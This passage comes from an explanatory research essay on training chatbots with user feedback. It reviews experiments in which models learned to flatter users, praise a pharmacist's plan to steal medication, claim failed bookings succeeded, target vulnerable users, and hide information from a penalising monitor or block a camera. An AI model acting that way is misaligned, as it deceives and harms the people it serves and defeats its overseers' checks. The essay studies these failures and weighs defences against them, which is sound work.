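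These results don't show that a user's words would work as well as the private label, because FACA uses only the label and not the visible message. The simulator is also given the user's true goal, and its instructions define "confirm" as agreeing with the right proposed action and "challenge" as pushing back on a wrong one. The label can therefore include a judgment of correctness that the designer couldn't make when she thanked the assistant for version B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a later version could extract the label from the message alone, and they leave tests with real users to future work.

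FACA allows the policy to raise its reward by changing the simulated user's state during the conversation. The simulator doesn't see the raw results from the assistant's tools, so it relies on what the assistant tells it. A false but convincing report could get a confirmation from the simulated user, and a reward of +1, before the final check exposed the failure. Zhao and colleagues also point out that FACA can reward unnecessary questions, since the user's answers count as progress, and can penalize a correct refusal if the user challenges it.

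The final check limits these problems but doesn't always correct them. Every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed in 39% of the smaller model's groups of attempts and 31% of the larger model's. In those groups, the outcome values were all zero, so only the reactions made credit differ between attempts, whatever weight FACA gave them. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, positive reactions rose from about 70% in the first 40 steps to 83% in the last 40. The assistant may have become more helpful, or better at getting agreement. Comparable figures from training without reaction values would help to distinguish these explanations.

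In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) also use information that real users wouldn't provide. Their simulated user writes private thoughts before replying, and a coach turns the thoughts and the reply into advice that guides the assistant's training. They trained the simulator on human conversations because ordinary assistant models tend to be too cooperative when they play the user. On one set of customer-service tasks, the same GPT-5.5 assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading general-purpose models played the user. A policy that trains with these models as users may therefore get agreement more easily than it would from people.

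## Do models trained on user reactions learn to shape the user?

A model whose reward depends on how users respond, like the one trained with FACA, can raise that reward in several ways besides giving better answers. It might learn to tell users what they want to hear. It might learn to elicit the response that the score counts, such as a click on a heart, without much changing what users think. Or it might learn to change what users believe or want. Version B of the suit answer pleases the designer and also gives her a false belief about her tax bill.

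In simulations, models have learned to change what users believe and do. The evidence from deployed chatbots mostly concerns pleasing users and eliciting clicks.

### Training on simulated approval

In the most detailed of these experiments, Williams and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and trained it further on ratings from simulated users. They wrote 28 scenarios in four settings and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate about 128,000 opening situations.

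| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | A user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling, and wants to continue | Support for the habit | To encourage it and leave out the harm |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | No mention of an error | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
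| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A user who tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals their politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

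In each round of training, the model talked with simulated users, and a second model rated its responses. The researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each response rather than a comparison between two. Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behavior.

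### Where the ratings came from

The rating model was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or GPT-4o-mini in the advice setting. Its prompt told it to predict how the user would rate the assistant's latest response, from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged over its uncertainty:

rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the rating model gave a probability of 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the response scored 7.1. For a conversation with two responses, the score was the average of the two ratings.

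Williams and colleagues describe no training of the rating model, so a fixed model computed the score from the conversation, as in transcript judging. But it judged by the user's approval rather than the quality of the answer. In the overspending scenario, for example, its prompt said that a vulnerable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". A judge with these instructions has a reaction weight close to 1, far above the one-third threshold in the suit example. The experiment is good evidence of what happens at that extreme, but not of what a model would learn from a judge instructed to check accuracy.

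The settings also differ in whether a user's reply could affect the score. Therapy and politics conversations ended after one response, so the rating model predicted the user's approval from only the opening message and that response. Booking and advice conversations had two responses, and when the rating model scored the second, its input included the user's reply to the first.

The advice setting comes closest to a case in which the assistant's message changes the user's state, which then changes the score. After the assistant's first response, another model estimated how likely the user was to take the harmful action, and the simulation drew the user's decision at random with a probability based on that estimate. The simulated user then reported the decision and how it had felt. The assistant responded, and the rating model scored this second response under instructions that the user rates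 according to their feelings. The assistant could therefore earn a higher second rating by using its first message to change the user's decision. Training greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action.

The researchers call this setup unrealistic because users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly. A real user might regret the decision before the conversation ended.

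In the therapy and politics settings, the models mainly pleased users who had already said or implied what they wanted. In the booking setting, a user who is told that the booking succeeded has a false belief, and one who is told that it's a bad time to travel may stop wanting the ticket. In the advice setting, users change what they do. These users were language models, though, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have changed their minds. Williams and colleagues call the behavior "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", a term they reserve for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a user's values.

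### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

Many people with a gambling problem would rate an assistant more highly for helping them stop, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Vulnerable users gave high ratings when the assistant encouraged them to continue, and the others gave high ratings when it told them not to. The opening descriptions also made vulnerable users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others seem independent.

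Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. A large majority of sensible users doesn't prevent this if the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose most users rate discouragement 8 and encouragement 2, while vulnerable users rate discouragement 3 and encouragement 9. The model then gets the highest ratings by encouraging only the vulnerable users, however few there are.

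| Policy | Average rating with 2% vulnerable users |
| --- | --- |
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Discourage everyone | 7.90 |
| Encourage only vulnerable users | 8.02 |

The majority's ratings lower the model's reward if it encourages everyone, but not if it treats vulnerable users differently. The model has to respond to both groups the same way only if it can't tell them apart.

The model learned to treat the two kinds of user differently even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of each kind, the descriptions differed only in the user's favorite color. The model learned to encourage people who liked red, and learned this faster than when the descriptions mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.

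In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the assistant had to work out during the conversation which kind it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The assistant also learned from the user's replies whether it could gain by encouraging that user, and it would have had that information regardless of what the rating model read.

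### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety examples from two public datasets to every round of training. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could give a developer false confidence. Those tests often failed to detect the problem anyway, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

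They then used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before each round. They tried a yes-or-no question, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

The booking results were the most worrying. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, for instance by suggesting other dates or destinations without mentioning the error. This happened even though the filter's input showed that the booking tool had failed, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deceptive.

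In therapy and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones that passed. In booking and advice, the filter missed much of the subtler steering. In all four settings, the conversations that passed were still ranked by approval alone. Such a filter can remove version B if it detects the tax error, but it does not favor the honest answer over an evasive one that the designer prefers.

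These results come from small models that are now more than two years old, and the researchers didn't test them with real users. Training on conversations of up to ten turns became unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two turns. The researchers expected better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiment couldn't show this.

Some evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF can teach models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. The television experiment by Liang and colleagues is the clearest case of approval training leading people to false beliefs, although the ratings used in that training also came from a model.

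### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reactions from real users of the Meta AI chatbot, who can press on a message and give it a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart, based on the response, the user's latest message and up to ten turns of earlier conversation.

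They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on stored prompts. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight on predicted hearts differed. In a live test, they randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Messages that got a heart | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
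| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100% | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. The 28% increase is convincing, but the 9.7% increase is less certain because the significance test (p = 0.034) treats prompts as independent, even though one user can send many. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

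The goodbyes are a clear case of eliciting a particular response. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. The model learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, the version with the higher weight said goodbye each time.

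But the goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain. If they were still twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by about 2%. Much of the rest probably came from tone. Han and colleagues found that responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

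The researchers report no visible reward hacking in the model trained with the lower weight, but it said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It may have learned a milder form of the same habit.

The study shows that training on a tiny share of reactions can make a chatbot more pleasing to real people and teach it tricks for getting clicks. It didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs or wishes changed. The model trained on stored prompts, so, like the policy trained with WILDREWARD, it could learn only what had pleased earlier users.

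Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with continued use. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that hearts measure benefit to the user, because people can also return to a product because it misleads them in ways they like.

### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

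According to OpenAI, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. These behaviors can influence what people believe or do, but OpenAI gives no measurements of their effects on users.

OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and it also relied on user approval when it decided to release the model. The small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well.

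A launch test that measures approval is a poor check on a model trained to win approval. Meta's heart predictor has the same weakness. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, but it can predict very well whether people will like a model without showing much about why. Han and colleagues propose using it to help decide which models to release, combined with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

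User feedback also helped expose the problem with GPT-4o. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Feedback from people who had time to notice a pattern may have been better evidence than quick ratings of single answers.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that future training would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Like ratings in hindsight, this change would help mainly with errors that users eventually discover.

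Meta's study is better evidence than the GPT-4o update that user reactions caused a change, because Meta's models differed only in the weight on hearts, while the update changed several things at once. Neither case involved an outside judge reading the user's next message.

### Which reaction the score counts

An older study, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), did use the user's next message. It labeled 3.1 million chatbot messages from the public deployment of Meta's BlenderBot by how the user responded to each, then trained classifiers to predict these labels without seeing the response. The chatbot then generated 20 possible messages at each turn, and a classifier picked the one with the highest score.

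| What the classifier predicts | Net preference over the original | Controversial messages | Unfriendly messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 points | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

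Net preference is the share of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the new message minus the share in which they preferred the original. GPT-3.5 identified controversial and unfriendly messages, and agreed with the researchers' labels more than 90% of the time.

Selecting messages that were likely to get any reply made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly, perhaps because people answer when they feel provoked. This explanation is a guess, since nobody talked to the new chatbots. Selecting for joy made the chatbot friendlier and roughly halved the share of controversial messages. Pang and colleagues note that this may not always be an improvement, since a chatbot that avoids upsetting people might also avoid serious subjects such as injustice.

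Training also had opposite effects on how often the two chatbots asked questions. In BlenderBot, selecting for any reply increased the share of messages that asked for information from 32.5% to 47.5%. In Meta's later study, rewarding hearts cut follow-up questions by about half. BlenderBot's score was higher for messages that kept the conversation going, while people tended to give hearts as they ended one. A developer who rewards "engagement" without specifying which reaction counts as engagement could get either result.

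Neither study tested whether a system would change what people want so that it could satisfy them more easily later. A simulated recommender did learn to do this in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023). It chose political content for simulated users and learned to polarize them with early recommendations, which made their later engagement more reliable. The causal diagrams of social media posts allow this strategy, and unlike most of the chatbot results, it involves a change in preferences. However, the simulation was small and designed so that users' opinions could change. The result therefore shows that an algorithm can discover the strategy when it works, but doesn't measure how often it works on people.

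### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares a model trained with a fixed judge that sees the user's replies to a model trained with the same judge when the replies are hidden. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the harmful behavior comes from showing the judge the replies and how much comes from a judge that would have preferred the bad answer anyway.

*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial comparison. It studied a robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall and chose among six combinations of speaking speed and detail. In one condition, the reward came from the user's rating. In another, three researchers watched remotely and counted a conversation as a success if it ended with thanks or a goodbye. In a third, they counted it as a success if it had at least two exchanges. Fast, detailed speech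 was among the best ways to get a second exchange, succeeding in 70 of 117 attempts. When thanks or a goodbye counted as success, it failed in all eight attempts and the robot rarely chose it. The robot therefore learned different ways of speaking from different reactions, but the study changed only what counted as success and didn't change what the observers could see. It also didn't train a language model or examine false beliefs.

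A direct test would start from one assistant and train it in three ways, using the same questions, users and judge:

| Version | What the judge sees after each assistant message |
| --- | --- |
| Replies shown | The user's actual reply |
| Replies hidden | No reply |
| Replies unconnected | A generic reaction chosen at random, whatever the assistant wrote |

The assistant would still receive the user's actual replies in all three versions. The third version, with random reactions, is necessary because hiding replies removes useful information as well as the incentive to influence them, and may make the transcript look strange to the judge. With random reactions, the judge still sees thanks and complaints, but the assistant can't affect them. If assistants misled users only when the judge saw actual replies, the likely cause would be the ability to influence those replies. If assistants misled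 users equally in all three versions, the cause would more likely be the judge's own errors or something the model had learned earlier.

The judge should be instructed to assess accuracy and usefulness, since a judge that predicts approval rewards pleasing the user even when it isn't given the user's reply. Before training, researchers should run a swap test to measure how strongly reactions affect the judge's scores. They should also include some questions the judge can answer and some that only the researchers can, such as the suit question for a judge without knowledge of the tax rule. Replies might improve the assistant on questions where users can report a real outcome and make it worse where they can't, and an overall average could hide both effects.

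The three kinds of influence need separate measurements. Before and after each conversation, the designer would privately report whether she thinks she can deduct the suit, what she plans to do and how satisfied she is. Her answers would never affect the reward. If she thanked the assistant more often but was no more satisfied and believed the same things, the assistant would have learned to elicit thanks. If she was also more satisfied, it would have learned to please her. If she more often believed that the suit was deductible, it would have learned to mislead her.

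Training would have to begin with simulated users, because deliberately training a system that might manipulate people raises ethical problems. Volunteers could then discuss low-stakes questions with the trained assistants and receive the correct answers afterwards. Each version would need several training runs, because thousands of conversations with one trained assistant would measure its behavior precisely but wouldn't show whether another run would have turned out differently.

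An easier first step could be to use the public code from Williams and colleagues to train two models in the advice setting, one as before and one with the user's report of the harmful action removed from the rating model's input. If the second model pushed fewer users into the action, the report probably contributed to the first model's behavior. If it pushed just as many, the rating model may have rated encouraging responses higher from the start.

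## Is it enough to hide the user's replies from the judge?

The simplest way to keep the designer's thanks out of the score is masking, or removing user replies from what the judge sees. Versions A and B of the suit conversation end after one exchange, so deleting her reply removes every reaction. Longer conversations are harder to mask because the user's messages contain requests as well as reactions. Even if the judge sees no reactions, the user's state of mind can affect the score through what she asks next.

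### Three forms of masking

Suppose version B continues. The designer writes, "Oh, that's wonderful, thank you so much! Can I deduct my train fares too?" The assistant answers, and she replies, "Great, you're a star." A developer could mask this transcript in three ways.

| What the developer does | What the judge reads | Reactions the judge can still see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes every user message after the first request | The suit question and both answers | Only those the assistant mentions |
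| Shows each answer with only the conversation before it | For the train answer, everything up to the train question | Her thanks for the suit answer, when the judge scores the train answer |
| Hides only the final reply | Everything except "Great, you're a star" | All but the last |

Deleting every later user message hides the most, but the judge then sees an answer about train fares without the question that prompted it, so it can't tell whether the assistant answered what the user asked. It also can't see any corrections the user makes.

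Hiding only the final reply does little in a long conversation. After ten exchanges, nine reactions remain.

Showing the judge each answer with only the conversation before it is a reasonable compromise. The judge always sees the request, although thanks from the user in earlier turns may still bias it in the assistant's favor.

### Predicting satisfaction without the reply

In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a judge that predicts a user's rating of an answer, from 1 to 5, without access to the user's next message. Its inputs are the earlier conversation, the current request, the answer, a profile of the user and notes on how that user rated answers in other kinds of task. The notes describe, for example, what separated the answers this user rated 3 from those they rated 4.

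The researchers tested it on 6,474 answers that 90 people had rated in Chinese-language conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning new skills. They used a weighted kappa to measure agreement.

| Method | Agreement with the user's rating |
| --- | --- |
| Best judge with no information about the user | 0.20 |
| Reusing the same user's rating of a comparable earlier answer | 0.30 |
| Judge with the user's profile and rating history | 0.36 |

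Much of the judge's success seems to come from information about how a particular person tends to rate, since reusing an old rating works almost as well. All the judges in this comparison used a small model, Qwen3-8B. In a test with 20 of the users, GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.42 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.34. No judge in the study saw the next message, so we can't tell how much masking reduced accuracy.

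Masking also doesn't change what the judge measures. A judge that predicts satisfaction, like the reward model in WILDREWARD, can favor version B without seeing the designer's thanks. Masking therefore helps only if the judge is instructed to assess something other than approval.

Wang and colleagues use their judge in PersTurnBench, a benchmark that compares assistants at 300 fixed points in past conversations. Each assistant writes one answer at each point, the judge scores it, and the conversation ends there. An assistant therefore can't affect the later requests it has to answer, whereas a policy can if it conducts the whole conversation during training.

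### An easier next question

A user's beliefs affect what she asks next. After the honest answer about her suit, the designer might ask which of her other costs she can deduct, including the spare room she works in. That question is hard, and the answer has many conditions. After the reassuring answer, she might ask where to enter the suit on the form, which is easy to answer.

Suppose a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 without reading any reactions. With invented numbers, the two conversations might go like this:

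| First answer | Score | Follow-up question | Score of second answer | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.8 | Hard | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Reassuring | 0.6 | Easy | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The judge correctly prefers the honest first answer, but the reassuring conversation has the higher total. Training on the sum would make reassurance more common. Taking averages doesn't help, since they are 0.65 and 0.75. If training multiplies the second score by a discount γ, reassurance wins when

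0.6 + 0.9γ > 0.8 + 0.5γ

which means γ > 0.5, so a light discount doesn't help either.

In a causal diagram of the kind that Everitt and colleagues use, masking can cut the path through her reaction, but it leaves this one:

assistant message → user state → next request → score of the next answer

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a similar problem in content recommendation. A system can make clicks easier to predict by changing its readers' opinions or by changing who its readers are. For instance, inflammatory articles might drive away moderate readers and leave a more predictable audience.

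An answer can also influence the next question harmlessly, as good teaching does. A clear explanation can resolve a confusion and so make the next question easier. But it can also prompt a harder question, and a score summed over all the answers would then penalize the explanation.

### Repeated thanks and early endings

The assistant can also put a masked reaction back into the transcript. A second message that begins "Glad that settled the suit!" shows the judge that the designer was pleased, even though the developer has deleted her words. An apology for an unhelpful answer likewise reveals her annoyance.

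These remarks are less reliable than her own reply, because the assistant could write "Glad that settled it" even after she had complained. If the judge rewards the phrase, the policy may learn to write it every time. Its reward would then no longer depend on her actual mood, but the score would still be wrong because the phrase would inflate it. A developer could test for this by adding and removing such phrases, as in a swap test, and could instruct the judge to ignore them.

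A satisfied user may also leave early, and whether this raises the score depends on how the developer combines the scores of separate messages. Adding up positive scores favors longer conversations, while a judge that only deducts points for mistakes favors shorter ones, because each further answer is another chance to make a mistake.

If message scores are averaged, ending a conversation early raises its score when the later answers would have been worse than those already given. *MUSE* (2026) averages message scores over a conversation, although the model it trains plays the user. Suppose the honest suit answer leads to two hard questions, and the three answers score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, for an average of 0.53. If the reassured designer instead leaves after one answer that scores 0.6, that conversation has the higher average.

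### Giving each message only its own score

Crediting each message only with its own score fixes the two-turn example. The honest first answer then gets 0.8 and the reassuring one 0.6, whatever the designer asks next. The 0.9 for answering the easy follow-up makes good answers to easy questions more common, but it doesn't reinforce the message that led to the question.

This works only together with masking, as a comparison of the four possible combinations shows.

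| | Judge sees the reply to the message it is scoring | Judge doesn't see that reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message also gets credit for later scores | The policy can gain from reactions and from easier requests | The policy can gain from easier requests, and from earlier reactions that affect later scores |
| Message gets only its own score | The policy can gain from reactions | The policy can't gain in either way within the conversation |

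Showing the judge each answer with only the conversation before it is enough to get the protection in the bottom-right cell, so the developer doesn't have to delete all the user's messages. The designer's thanks for the suit answer may still raise the score of the train answer, but the suit answer gets no credit for that increase.

### What early questions lose

Per-message credit undervalues messages that are useful mainly for what they make possible later. A clarifying question, for example, answers nothing by itself. A patient explanation of why ordinary clothing doesn't count may later save the designer from making the same mistake with shoes.

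*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on tasks with simulated users, such as planning trips and persuading people. When each message earned only the reward that came right after it, most messages earned nothing and training quickly collapsed. For example, in a game where the model guesses what the user is thinking of, a good question earns no reward even though it narrows down the answer. The best of the four methods compared gave every message in a conversation equal credit and made early progress worth more than late progress. But the failed method rewarded only visible progress, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a judge that recognized a good question.

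Human annotators may undervalue questions too, since they usually compare next messages without seeing what follows. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this makes annotators prefer a complete answer based on a guess over a question that would have clarified what the user meant. The researchers instead simulated users' answers to each clarifying question and labeled the question by whether the model's next message gave each user the answer they wanted. Models trained on these labels scored 4 to 5% higher on a measure of correct answers than models trained on ordinary labels. The answers that users wanted came from an existing dataset, so the model couldn't earn credit by changing what a user wanted.

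*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) credits responses more broadly for their later effects by simulating the next few exchanges and scoring the resulting conversation. In one example, a user asks for a program to split a text file into words. One response provides code that makes several unrequested changes to the text, and the other asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but scores based on two or three simulated exchanges strongly favored the question.

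In a writing study with 201 human participants, the model trained with this method also raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

But simulating later exchanges lets the user's state affect the reward again. One part of Wu and colleagues' reward compares the final result with a reference solution, so the assistant can't raise that part by pleasing anyone. For another part, a language model rates how engaging the conversation is, and a third deducts points for how much the user has to read and write. An assistant might gain on the third part by getting the user to accept an early answer, although a wrong result would lower its score on the first.

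### Foresight in place of outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues propose keeping credit for useful early steps without waiting to see what follows. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes the quantity that training maximizes at each step:

ordinary training: r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

MONA: r_t + f_t

Here r_t is the immediate reward for a message, and f_t is the judge's estimate of how much that message will help with the rest of the task. The judge makes this estimate before seeing what happens next. The agent can no longer gain by setting up later rewards, but it can still gain by making the current message look more useful than it is.

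Suppose the designer had asked only whether she can deduct "work clothes". The assistant could guess that she means a uniform, or it could ask what she means. Judged as answers, the guess might score 0.6 and the question 0.2. A judge with foresight predicts that her reply will probably settle the matter, so it adds 0.6 to the question's score. The question then scores 0.8, which is higher than the guess, and the judge doesn't need to read her reply.

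The judge has to estimate the benefit to the user, not future scores. If it predicted the later scores in the two-turn example, it would add 0.5 to the honest answer and 0.9 to the reassuring one, and the reassuring answer would again score higher. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar warning about asking a prediction market for the estimate. Traders might notice that a step sets up a successful trick and bet on a high reward without mentioning the trick.

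### What the MONA experiments found

In the programming experiment described earlier, the model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward than the one that wrote trivially easy tests, but the MONA model's programs did better on the held-back tests.

Their loan experiment is closer to a conversation, because the wording of one step influences a later decision. A model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A separate model penalized any mention of nationality.

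Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances more doubtfully. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made little difference to its performance.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the judge's estimate with an observed result. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and scored the rewriting step by how well that copy did. The rewriting model again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to influence the frozen copy. Scoring an assistant's message by how a simulated user responds has the same weakness, even if the simulator never changes.

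In a third experiment, a simple agent on a grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task after one box, but the agent could block the camera and push in a second. Agents that planned far ahead learned to block it, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the estimates of future benefit less accurate, at least one planning horizon still gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

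Those estimates started from the value of a known good strategy, which no judge of real conversations would have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried estimates from simple trained classifiers in the same grid task. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with perfect estimates. Heath trained for at most a few thousand steps, against about a million in the original, and most of the results come from single runs. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of camera blocking is only weak evidence that learned estimates are safe.

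None of these experiments involved a user whose beliefs could change. Farquhar and colleagues mention one turn of dialogue as a natural step for MONA, but the language models in their tests took only two steps. They also expect systems trained with MONA to lose some performance, because a policy can't learn a good strategy if the judge doesn't foresee its value. In early 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

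### Choosing between trained models

Even if every message earns only its own score, a developer can bring the incentive back when choosing which model to keep. Krueger and colleagues studied population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. In one test, an agent repeatedly played a game against its own past choices. Cooperating would help it in later rounds, but training rewarded it only for the current one, so learning to cooperate counted as a failure. Simple learning algorithms passed tests of this kind, but adding population-based training could make failures common. In a simulated news service, population-based training also made users' interests change faster and by more.

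A developer who trains several assistants and keeps the one with the highest average conversation score makes a similar selection by hand. If one assistant reassures its users, those users may ask easier questions, which would raise its average. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in their simple tests but not in the news simulation. Developers of assistants can compare candidates on the same stored requests, as PersTurnBench does, so that none gets easier questions.

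## How can a judge use the replies without rewarding influence on the user?

If a judge never sees the designer's replies, it can't reward the assistant for her gratitude, but it also can't use her information that the tax office disallows suits. Developers who want to keep that information need another way to limit how much the assistant's message can affect the score by influencing her and therefore her reply.

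Some methods change how the judge uses the user's reply, and others replace that reply with one that the assistant had less chance to influence.

### Telling the judge to ignore thanks and mood

The simplest method is to add an instruction to the judge's prompt, such as "Don't change the score because the user sounds pleased or annoyed. Use the reply only for what it tells you about the answer." The designer's state still shapes her reply, and the judge still reads that reply, but the instruction should lower w, the weight the judge gives to her reaction.

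A brief search found no experiment that compared a judge's scores with and without such an instruction. Running a swap test with both prompts would measure the difference. The closest human evidence is discouraging, since workers in a study by Siro and colleagues often gave irrelevant films high relevance scores when the user had accepted them.

It may help to have the judge look for something definite, such as whether the conversation is moving forward, instead of the user's mood. Zhao and colleagues say that FACA's labels describe this progress, not how the user feels. By that standard, "Lovely, thank you, but that's the wrong flight" counts against the assistant, and a grumpy "Fine, book it" counts in its favor. However, the simulator that wrote the replies also assigned the labels, so we don't know how well an outside judge would assign them.

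An instruction that only partly works can leave the wrong answer ahead. Suppose it cuts w from 0.5 to 0.2. The judge who knows more about tax then scores the honest answer higher. The judge who knows less rates the honest answer 0.7 and the reassuring one 0.6, but the reassuring one still wins by 0.66 to 0.62.

Even a judge who follows the instruction perfectly can be misled, because a reply can reveal a false belief without expressing thanks or a mood. The designer might write, "So I'll enter it under business expenses." A judge who is unsure of the rule could take her acceptance as a sign that the advice was sound. The instruction also excludes some good evidence, such as "Thank you, finally!" from someone whose program has just started working.

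### Checking what the user claims

A stricter method hides the user's reply from the judge. One model reads the reply and lists any statements that can be checked. A separate process checks them against a source outside the conversation, such as the tax office's website or a set of software tests. The judge then receives the assistant's answer and the results of the checks.

If the designer writes that the tax office doesn't accept suits, the check confirms it and the judge marks version B down. "You've saved me a fortune" also depends on a checkable claim, that she can deduct the suit. The check refutes that claim, so her thanks would help expose the wrong answer. Her state still affects which claims she makes, but not whether they are true.

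The evidence for this method is indirect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that corrections contain information that model judges miss, but they didn't give a judge independently verified claims. The same brief search found no training experiment that gave a judge such claims.

A judge has to check the replies against something outside the conversation. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a simulated user reports after each turn whether it has reached its goal, and a separate judge decides at the end whether the assistant helped the user reach it. But the judge bases its decision on the transcript and a description of the goal, so if the assistant gives a false answer and the user believes it, the judge can catch the mistake only from its own knowledge. In the main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro played both the user and the judge, so the two probably had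 many of the same gaps in knowledge. The paper also tests a DeepSeek model as the judge, which addresses bias toward a particular model family but still doesn't provide an outside source.

Another weakness is that the assistant can still gain by discouraging corrections. In the earlier example, users correct 40% of wrong answers, but only 10% when the assistant sounds certain. If developers check only the answers that users dispute, sounding certain raises the share of wrong answers that go undetected from 60% to 90%. If developers also check a random half of the undisputed answers, sounding certain raises that share from 30% to 45%. The assistant stops gaining from users' silence only when developers check every answer, which may be expensive.

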